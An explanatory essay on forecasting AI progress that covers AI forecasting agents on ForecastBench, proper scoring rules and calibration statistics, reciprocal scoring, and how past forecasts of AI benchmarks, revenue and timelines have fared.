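Language models are better suited to forecasting ordinary events, where they can search for evidence and people can check the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute tests them on ForecastBench, a set of yes-or-no questions about the near future, and compares their scores with those of superforecasters. In February 2026 the institute published LEAP's forecasts of when AI would beat the superforecasters' score. The median forecasts were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public.

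In July the institute announced that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters, according to Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter on forecasting. Parity here means that the difference between them was too small to detect statistically. This doesn't establish that the agents are equally good, since a test with too few questions can miss a real difference. It also falls short of winning, which is what LEAP had asked about.

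AI agents have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament on current events. An agent from the company Preseen came third in the spring of 2026, and at the time of the newsletter, AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in the unfinished summer cup. The newsletter's writer, who works with Preseen, had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks they are close, though he compares these results to exhibition matches.

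Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, set out its objections before the July announcement, when people still led on ForecastBench. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that the human score comes from a single exercise in 2024. AI systems answer different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty, which adds uncertainty. Many questions are about weather, sport or financial data, where quick access to data matters more than judgement, and most of the longer-range questions have no answers yet.

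Its last objection is that several AI systems enter every two weeks, so one could beat the human score by luck. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would succeed is 64%. The same caution applies to a cup with many bots.

Good Judgment has an obvious interest in people outperforming bots, but people also did better in Metaculus's own tests, and for longer than the cups might suggest. Metaculus's team of professional forecasters outscored a team of the best bots in each of four quarterly contests up to mid-2025, although the gap in one quarter could have been chance. In May 2026, the professionals still ranked above every individual bot on its leaderboard.

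AI systems' ability to do research quickly may matter more than whether they top the forecasting rankings. Telling the Future estimates that a language model can do in half an hour what would take its writer a week, and for one question Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents. A minister could ask such a system how its forecast would change under fifty different policies, which would be too much work for any human panel. But ForecastBench scores predictions of what will happen, and a system could be excellent at those and still be wrong about what a policy would change.

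## Scoring forecasts for calibration and precision

Contests like ForecastBench need a formula to score forecasts against outcomes, and forecasters adapt to it. Suppose the penalty were the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. A forecaster who believed that a model had a 70% chance of passing a test would expect an average penalty of 0.42 if she reported 70%, but only 0.30 if she reported 100%. A proper scoring rule removes this incentive to exaggerate, because a forecaster gets her best score on average by reporting what she believes.

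### The Brier score and its parts

The most common proper rule, the Brier score, squares the gap. For *N* yes-or-no questions, with stated probabilities *p* and outcomes *o*, it is:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If a forecaster believes *p* but states *q*, her expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². Her stated forecast doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only if she states *p*.

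The score also splits into parts. Group the forecasts by stated probability, so that group *k* has *n*ₖ forecasts of *p*ₖ, of which a share *ō*ₖ came true. With *ō* for the share of all questions that came true:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k-\bar o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{base uncertainty}}$$

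Anders, Bea, Carlos and Dina, the four invented forecasters who answered the same hundred questions, score as follows:

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anders (40% on everything) | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.240 |
| Bea (93% and 4%) | 0.205 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.445 |
| Carlos (95% and 45%) | 0.0925 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.2425 |
| Dina (70% and 10%) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.150 |

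Carlos scores slightly worse than Anders, who knows only the base rate, even though a funder could correct Carlos's numbers to match Dina's. The components of a score therefore matter as well as the total when choosing which forecaster to listen to.

Base uncertainty depends only on the questions, so scores on different sets of questions aren't comparable. For example, Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* reports that prediction markets on sport beat a constant guess of 50% by only 0.04 Brier points, while Metaculus's professional forecasters beat a similar baseline by 0.13 on mostly geopolitical questions. Sports leagues work hard to keep matches even, so there is less for a forecaster to know.

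### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is also proper. The penalty is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The two rules differ most over confident mistakes. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it one in a million, their Brier scores are 0.98 and almost 1. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 13.8, and a forecast of 0% would get an infinite penalty.

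Forecasters quite often give probabilities of 0% or 100%. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues analysed 888,328 geopolitical forecasts and found that 19% were at one of these extremes. They had to change these to 1% and 99% to use the logarithmic score.

If the event doesn't happen, both rules score the two forecasters almost equally. The one who said 1% receives a penalty of 0.01 under the logarithmic score and 0.0001 under the Brier score, and the other receives a penalty of almost zero.

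### Scoring a curve of dates

A forecast of when AI will cross a threshold is a whole curve of probabilities. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) handles this by applying the Brier score to every possible deadline and adding up the results:

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \bigl(F(t) - \mathbf{1}[t \ge T]\bigr)^2\,dt$$

*F*(*t*) is the forecaster's probability that the event has happened by time *t*, and *T* is the time it happens. The bracketed indicator is 0 before *T* and 1 from then on.

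The forecaster who gave the eight-hour threshold 30% by the end of 2027, 55% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2031 can serve as an example. Suppose her curve passes through 65% and 73% in the years between, a second forecaster expects the threshold later, and a model crosses it in 2029. Scoring only the year-ends keeps the arithmetic simple:

| End of | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Crossed? | First's running total | Second's running total |
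|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30% | 5% | No | 0.090 | 0.003 |
| 2028 | 55% | 15% | No | 0.393 | 0.025 |
| 2029 | 65% | 30% | Yes | 0.515 | 0.515 |
| 2030 | 73% | 45% | Yes | 0.588 | 0.818 |
| 2031 | 80% | 60% | Yes | 0.628 | 0.978 |

At the end of 2028 the threshold has not been crossed, but both forecasts can already be partly scored. Statisticians who study waiting times, such as how long patients survive, call an unfinished wait right-censored. *Countdown Regression* (2018) adapts the CRPS to such cases by penalising the probability that a forecaster put on dates before the cut-off. The logarithmic version's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability left on later dates, which is −ln(0.45), or 0.80, for the first forecaster and −ln(0.85), or 0.16, for the second. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) proves that an extension of the logarithmic score to censored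 waits is strictly proper, so any forecast other than the honest one scores worse on average.

The second forecaster's big early lead had vanished by the end of 2029, which is a good reason not to rely much on partial scores. At the end of 2028, someone who was sure of 2029 and someone who was sure of "never" would both have a perfect record. Until the event happens, a partial score can only show which forecasters' dates were too early.

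The scorer should also use the same final deadline whether or not the event has happened. If deadlines after 2028 counted only when a model had already crossed the threshold, a forecaster would improve her score by claiming near certainty for all of them, since they would count only when she was right.

Progress can also push AI capabilities beyond what a benchmark can measure, which cuts off the observations needed to score a forecast. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) shows how to keep a score proper when the cut-off varies, provided its timing is independent of the event's timing after accounting for known factors. AI benchmarks often break this condition. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its March task suite, so progress towards a 20-hour horizon can no longer be measured reliably on that suite just as models get close to the threshold.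 Recording the threshold as "not reached so far" would unfairly favour people who had expected slow progress.

### How many outcomes a calibration check needs

Suppose a forecaster says 80% about many questions, and a ministry suspects that only 70% of them come true. It will accept a 5% risk of wrongly accusing a calibrated forecaster and wants an 80% chance of catching an overconfident one. The standard formula for the number of independent questions gives:

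$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.8\times0.2} + 0.84\sqrt{0.7\times0.3}}{0.8-0.7}\right)^2 \approx 110$$

If a forecaster gives each of 110 events an 80% chance, about 88 should happen if the forecaster is calibrated, and about 77 if the forecaster is overconfident and the true frequency is 70%. Luck commonly moves either count by four or five, so a few dozen questions aren't enough to tell the two apart. The number of questions needed roughly quadruples when the gap between the stated probability and the true frequency halves. The ministry would need about 30 questions if the true frequency were 60%, but about 420 if it were 75%.

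Few AI forecasters have that many forecasts with known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that only 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament had known answers, and some of those were about subjects other than AI, such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons.

Questions about AI progress are far from independent. One release can settle many of them at once, as GPT-6 Astra did for ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath in September 2026. Reasoning models raised scores in both mathematics and programming, and a chip shortage would presumably slow progress in both. Measurement errors can also affect many results at once, as when METR's correction in March lowered the horizons of many recent models. Answers to the same question for 2027 and 2028 are almost certainly correlated too.

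If every pair of *m* questions has a correlation of ρ, they carry as much information about calibration as this many independent ones:

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.2, 110 questions count as 4.8 independent ones. Ten thousand would still count as just under five, because the equivalent number of independent questions can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation.

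Nobody has measured this correlation well for AI, but ordinary variation in the pace of progress could produce a value of 0.2. Suppose that fast and slow years are equally common, and that events to which a forecaster gives 80% happen 98% of the time in fast years and 62% of the time in slow ones. She is perfectly calibrated in the long run, and the outcomes of questions from the same year have a correlation of 0.2. But about 108 of her 110 events happen in a fast year and only about 68 in a slow year, so one slow year makes her look worse than the forecaster whose 80% events happen 70% of the time. If each year were independent of the others, the ministry would need about 23 years of such questions to run its test.

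A leaderboard for a single year has the same weakness, because after a year of rapid AI progress the optimists will be at the top, including those who are optimistic about everything. Adding questions about elections and epidemics helps test general forecasting skill, but then much of the record isn't about AI.

### What rounding costs good forecasters

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion would succeed at about 30%. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this to mean the odds were good. The officer who wrote the report had expected readers to take it as "not too good".

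Numbers prevent this kind of misunderstanding, but they might still contain meaningless detail. Friedman and colleagues tested this on forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 in tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. They divided the 0% to 100% scale into bins, moved every forecast to the middle of its bin, and measured how much worse the Brier scores became. Two bins roughly match phrases like "we judge that", and three match low, moderate and high confidence. Because forecasts about the same question are correlated, the researchers based their statistics on 380 questions rather than 888,328 forecasts.

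| Rounded to | All forecasters, mean (median) loss | Superforecasters, mean (median) loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bins | 31.4% (22.1%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |
| 3 bins | 11.8% (7.3%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |
| 7 equal bins | 1.9% (1.2%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| 7 bins of current official US intelligence terms | 0.7% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |

Rounding raised superforecasters' Brier scores by large percentages partly because those scores were so small to begin with. If a forecaster gives an event a 2% chance and it doesn't happen, her Brier score is 0.0004. Rounding her forecast to 25%, the midpoint of the lower of two bins, makes the score 0.0625, or 156 times as large.

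Rounding superforecasters' probabilities into seven equal bins reduced accuracy across the whole scale, but near 50% the loss averaged only 1.8%. On average, rounding detectably reduced a superforecaster's accuracy until the scale had about 11 bins, each roughly nine percentage points wide. The true number is probably higher, since a longer record would reveal smaller losses. One hour of training in probability made people's forecasts informative at a finer scale, while education and numeracy made little difference.

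There is good evidence that a skilled forecaster's 30% differs from her 40%, but none that her 31.4% differs from her 31%. Under the Brier score, an error of 0.4 percentage points worsens the score by 0.000016 on average, which is too little to detect in any realistic record. People disagree about whether rounding is the right way to measure precision. The LessWrong discussion *precision of sets of forecasts* includes both the criticism that such methods are "hot flaming garbage" and the reply that it depends on which scoring rule one cares about.

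The study doesn't show how precise a long-range forecast should be. The average forecast was made 76 days before its question closed, and although the losses were similar at the shorter and longer horizons in the data, Friedman and colleagues make no claim about forecasts over several years. Fine distinctions depend on discrimination, which seems likely to weaken as forecasts look further ahead. Someone who can tell a 30% event from a 40% event next month may be able to say only that an event in 2035 is possible.

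The study's results for extreme probabilities are a reason for caution about catastrophe forecasts. When it divided the probability scale into seven equal bins and rounded all forecasters' estimates in the lowest and highest bins (below about 14% or above 86%) to the middle of the bin, the median Brier score improved by 0.5% and the median logarithmic score by 7.5%. Many people's extreme forecasts were evidently too extreme. The same rounding made superforecasters' scores much worse, so some people can estimate small probabilities well over a few months. But the lowest bin contains both 0.38% and 3%, the medians that superforecasters and AI experts, respectively, gave for human extinction from AI by 2100, so this test can't show whether the eightfold difference between them is meaningful.

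### Overestimating rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster's good record can't show that their small probabilities are accurate. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, predicting events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. F knows the true probability of every event and states it. G does the same, except that he never states a probability below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that F would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

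These figures can be checked. If *d* is G's average disadvantage per question and *s* is the standard deviation of the difference between their scores, the number needed is approximately:

$$N = \left(\frac{1.645\,s}{d}\right)^2$$

G's floor, ε, is 0.01. When an event's true probability *p* is below the floor, G's expected Brier score is worse by (ε − *p*)². Averaging this over all events gives *d* = ε³/3, or about 0.00000033. Under the logarithmic score, *d* is about ε²/4, or 0.000025.

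In the original set-up, F and G answer different questions, so *s* includes all the luck in both records. For the Brier score, *s*² is 0.078 and *N* is about two trillion. For the logarithmic score, *s*² is 0.5 and *N* is about two billion. Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of a trillion for Brier is therefore about right, but their estimate of a hundred million for the logarithmic score is about twenty times too low. In their footnote, they track only the powers of ε and drop constants such as the 4 in ε²/4, which matters little for Brier but a lot for the logarithmic score.

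The correction makes their case look stronger, but it matters far less than the assumption that F and G answer different questions. In most tournaments, everybody answers the same ones. F and G would then give identical forecasts, and get identical scores, on the 99% of questions where the true probability is above 1%. Luck on those questions would therefore not affect the difference between their total scores, which would come only from the rare events.

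| Set-up | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different questions, with the constants included | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same questions | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

The last row is rough, because only about five of the events would happen, but the number of questions needed is clearly around a thousand. A platform could write a thousand questions about unlikely events, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month. Bigger errors can be detected with fewer questions. If someone keeps giving 1% to events whose true probability is one in a million, 300 independent questions would probably pass without a single event. If 1% were right, the chance of that would be under 5%. So Narayanan and Kapoor overstate the difficulty when they call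 a systematic overestimate of tail risks "simply empirically undetectable".

F's advantage would still be hard to detect in practice. If the correlation between questions is even 0.01, 1,100 of them carry about as much information as 92 independent ones. Real forecasters don't know the true probabilities either, so F's other mistakes could hide her advantage. The thousand questions would also test only how someone handles small probabilities about bombings or earthquakes. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that such skill carries over to extinction from AI, which resembles nothing anyone has forecast before. That objection doesn't depend on the figures of a hundred million or a trillion.

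They add that scoring rules push people towards high estimates of rare risks. The logarithmic score penalises an underestimate so severely when the event happens, they argue, that a forecaster with a wide range of estimates does best to pick one near the top. Suppose she thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. Her best answer is the mean, about 0.5%, which is five times the logarithmic midpoint of 0.1%. But 0.5% is also the probability she assigns to the event, given her doubt about which figure is right, so the rule has not made her exaggerate. However, a reader who sees only "0.5%" won't know that she thinks 0.01% is just as plausible as 1%.

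### Scoring forecasters against each other

Rules that score forecasts against outcomes cannot reward anyone today for a good forecast about 2100. In a 2021 preprint, *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed scoring such forecasts against other people's forecasts. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, splits them into separate groups, and pays each person based on how close their forecast is to another group's median.

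Rewarding forecasters for predicting what careful people will say is meant to make them work out the answer carefully, but they can also win without doing so. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all write zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing only their own answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, and everyone expects serious work to lead to the same answer, only the third outcome is stable.

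A forecaster might also hold back something only she knows, because the other group can't take it into account. To address this, the paper proposes large teams that share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%.

Karger and colleagues first tested the method in June 2021 on questions whose answers could be checked. They randomly assigned 1,284 people recruited online to three groups and asked them to forecast the values of ten quantities on 30 June, including COVID-19 cases, the oil price and the temperature in Sydney. One group could win prizes for forecasts close to the outcomes, another for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters, and the third received prizes at random. The first two groups' central estimates were about equally accurate, with median standardised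 errors of −0.53 and −0.52 (lower is better), compared with −0.34 for the third group.

On a second measure, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the group scored on outcomes. But this measure added up the squared distances between each person's five percentile estimates and the true value, which penalises people for admitting uncertainty. In the paper's illustration, a forecaster gives 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees as her percentiles for New York, and the temperature turns out to be 75. Her penalty is 1,125. If she had answered 80 for all five, it would have been 125. The measure isn't a proper scoring rule, so the experiment is decent evidence about best guesses but weak evidence about probabilities, which a catastrophe forecast consists of.

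In a second study, in August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many American lives 11 COVID-19 policies and two bundles of policies would each save. The teams didn't communicate, yet their rankings had a correlation of 0.83. Some of the ranking fits later research, such as the low place of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. Their choice of a three-week stay-at-home order as the most effective single policy fits less well, although the order in the question was stricter than most real ones.

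The forecasts of total deaths agreed but were far too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the United States reported just under 379,000. For 2021 the forecast was about 110,000, but the country had passed 316,000 by the end of September. Two teams that read the same epidemiological models can agree closely and both be wrong in the same direction. Of the 19 people who completed a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and the other seven said they sometimes hadn't.

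The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal incentives for its long-range questions, rewarding forecasters for predicting their colleagues' estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the method worked in the COVID-19 setting but doubt two of its assumptions when the subject is extinction from AI. The first is that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, which requires evidence for them to find. The second is that forecasters have no easier way to predict their colleagues' estimates. They have had one since the tournament published its medians, because they can start from 3% or 0.38% and adjust a little for the news. Later tournaments might then produce a narrower range of estimates without anyone having learned anything about the risk.

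Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock make a more modest case for the method in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. They argue that it could save an enormous number of lives even if it improved forecasts only one to five years ahead. Organisers could also check some of the answers against events over that range. The three would also use the method to judge which questions are worth asking and which policies would reduce a risk.

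## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Many of the shorter-range AI forecasts that gave dates can now be checked. Since 2021, most skilled forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve on difficult tests. Many other forecasts have overestimated progress, and how large either kind of error appears depends on who chose the examples.

Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* says that most arguments about long-range forecasting are anecdotal. People who believe in it cite a few old forecasts that look prescient, and sceptics cite a few that failed badly. AI forecasting has examples of both. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says Daniel Kokotajlo "got it all right" in his 2021 blog post "What 2026 Looks Like", with some exceptions, such as a predicted rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast,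 graded against reality* (2026) covers the "loudest" public predictions, and by August only one of the five with known outcomes had come true.

Predictions that attract attention tend to be extreme, so they probably fail more often than ordinary ones, and people remember a prescient blog post because it turned out to be right. A fairer test is to set the questions in advance, record everyone's answers, and count every question whose outcome becomes known.

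### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament passes that test. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported on its first 38 questions with known answers. Four of them were about AI reaching high scores in mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The table shows the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for the probability each group had given to what happened:

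| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI progress surprised both groups, especially the superforecasters. But over all 38 questions, which also covered energy and weapons, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. Experts were too optimistic on some other topics. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' was $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a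 year from the air by then. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. If experts generally expect fast progress in their own field, that would explain why they did better than superforecasters on AI and worse on hydrogen.

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but neither beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy a lot. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation. The choice of questions somewhat favored the rules, because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. On the AI benchmarks, predicting no change would have done very badly.

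The correlations between participants' accuracy on the tournament's short-range questions and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The organisers had hoped that this accuracy would show whose long-range estimates to trust. With so few questions, luck strongly affects who ranks as accurate, which would hide a modest correlation. Still, these results give almost no help in choosing between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% for human extinction from AI.

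### Other contests and surveys up to 2023

Forecasters had also underestimated AI progress before the tournament. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt started a series of contests to forecast benchmark scores. According to Sarma and colleagues, the result on MATH was far higher than forecasters had thought likely. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt did best, and superforecasters on the platform Hypermind did worst. By the second year machine-learning researchers had improved, while superforecasters' predictions were still too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead reports that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did, so it isn't clear which group did worse.

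An analysis by Open Philanthropy of a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes found that forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. If they had generally expected AI progress to be slow, they would have underestimated all of these.

Survey forecasts look better. In 2016, 352 AI researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked their answers after ChatGPT appeared and concluded that, overall, they had got the pace "just right". By then AI could write a high-school essay but couldn't fold laundry or beat people at Angry Birds. But an overall judgment can hide large errors on individual milestones that cancel out, and more recent forecasts weren't always better. In mid-2022, months before ChatGPT, researchers still thought a machine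 that could write a high-school history essay was years away.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

The group AI Digest asked people around the end of 2024 to forecast the state of AI one year later, and 421 did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the outcomes:

| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
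| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

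These are good forecasts of benchmarks, and much better than the tournament's. But the respondents were unusual. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and most had come to the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and social media. They were also forecasting only a year ahead.

The FrontierMath median was nearly perfect partly because of when the survey ran. While it was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, this was already above the median that earlier respondents had forecast for the end of 2025. They had expected less progress in a year than occurred within weeks, and later respondents' forecasts brought the overall median close to the actual result.

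The overestimate on SWE-bench Verified may be partly due to faulty problems in the benchmark. An OpenAI audit found that about 82 of the 500 problems had tests that reject correct solutions. A programmer who solved every problem correctly without having seen those tests would score about 84%, which is below the forecast of 88%. Epoch AI had earlier doubted that faulty problems were holding scores to about 80%, because it believed that only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty.

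The forecasts were furthest off on revenue, which reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an out-of-date starting figure, but this explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the true rate at the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, would have brought it to only $19.2 billion.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421, also underestimated revenue. She reported on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had forecast only $17 billion. Unlike the survey's medians, her benchmark forecasts were nearly all somewhat too high. She had previously thought that she and others underestimated benchmarks and overestimated usefulness. Her median forecast for December 2026 is $110 billion for the same three companies. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July, so her forecast will probably be too low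 again.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its models. Respondents gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Epoch AI considers the 30% forecast an underestimate, and respondents' written explanations support that, since many hadn't expected models to help novices much. A fourth question, about persuasion, couldn't be resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

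### Panel forecasts that events overtook

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has recorded its members' forecasts since the summer of 2025. Late that year, members forecast AI scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports median expert forecasts of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

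This apparent five years of progress in a few weeks comes from a set of only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. A reader commenting on the institute's post noted that the previous four best models had each solved one, and that between them they had solved three different problems. Five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 62%. Luck can also raise the best score so far, because many models are tried and only the highest result counts. Todd puts the record at 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight problems out of 15. The experts' forecasts were therefore too low, but the benchmark is too coarse to show by how many years.

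The panel's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon are more informative. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The experts' forecast implies one doubling every 216 days over the remaining 255 days, slower than even METR's long-run rate of one every 196.5 days since 2019. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported.

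Benjamin Todd, who sits on the panel, used several of these questions in his October 2026 review of the previous 18 months. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, that experts did somewhat better, and that only company leaders were too optimistic. Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel, yet by September 2026 AI had nearly reached the 97% score on FrontierMath that he had forecast for 2030. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed it by July.

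Todd chose which forecasts to include, and he had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so he is not a neutral judge, though he does report his own failures. The timing of the review also favours his conclusion that people underestimated AI. In October, a forecast for December may already have proved too low, but it can't yet have proved too high because AI has two months left to catch up. For example, Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue rate at the end of 2026 may be too high, but he can't count it as a miss yet. This timing can't explain the FrontierMath result, which came years earlier than forecast.

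Todd's most dramatic example is mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, researchers' median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions, each with a $1 million reward. In the summer of 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one that year. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In September OpenAI claimed a solution to one of them. Mathematicians haven't formally validated it, which could take several years, so for now these forecasts should be counted as probably wrong. Todd adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, so even if the proof failed, forecasters would still have reason to be surprised by AI's progress.

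Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Company leaders' dates for AI advances have mostly been too early. Todd's rule of thumb is that things they promised in six months took six to 18. He calls this only a little too optimistic, which seems generous, since at the upper end a three-year promise would take nine years. AI Forecast Ledger lists four misses, including Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that it would be writing 90% of code by then. Amodei's company, Anthropic, has also predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives that about a 6% chance.

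*AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred, according to the group that wrote it, although it did better than most stories about the future would. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress was running at about 65% of the story's pace, so a year in the story was taking about 18 months. That figure comes from averaging the predictions within each category, then averaging the categories. Counting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher mostly because seven of the predictions concern computing power, where events were close to schedule. The forecasters prefer the lower figure because they care less about computing power than about what AI can do with it.

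The parts of the grade differ widely:

- On SWE-bench Verified, the story had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. They reached 74.5%.
- OpenAI's yearly revenue rate was about $20 billion, a little above the story's $18 billion, but its value rose to $500 billion about four months late.
- METR's 80% time horizon was moving at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the forecasters' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph they had published, which contained an error.

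The 0.66 figure is the fair one for scoring what readers were told in April 2025, but the higher figure is a better test of the model.

The worst score was for how much AI speeds up AI companies' own software research. One of the graders explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that this mostly reflects a lower estimate of where AI stood in early 2025, not slow progress since. But this speed-up drives everything in the story's later chapters, so being roughly on schedule in 2025 is weak evidence for its predictions for 2027.

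The grade has since risen. Todd reports that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the story's pace. In the story, the largest AI company earns at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's actual rate was around $65 billion. Lifland recalls in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story's overall timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. It is therefore reasonable to hold it against Kokotajlo if events happen later than the story predicted.

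Older predictions of human-level AI look worse. In a 2012 study, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala gathered 95 of them and found that both experts and non-experts most often said human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away. The experts contradicted one another, and their predictions looked just like the ones that had already failed. This counts against the idea that people always underestimate AI. It is still consistent with the recent record, because someone can expect human-level AI far too soon and also greatly underestimate next year's mathematics scores.

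### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Good evidence on long-range forecasting is rare, partly because people are reluctant to wait years for results. Old forecasts are often too vague to score, and Open Philanthropy notes that the statistics needed to check a precise forecast may no longer exist by its target date.

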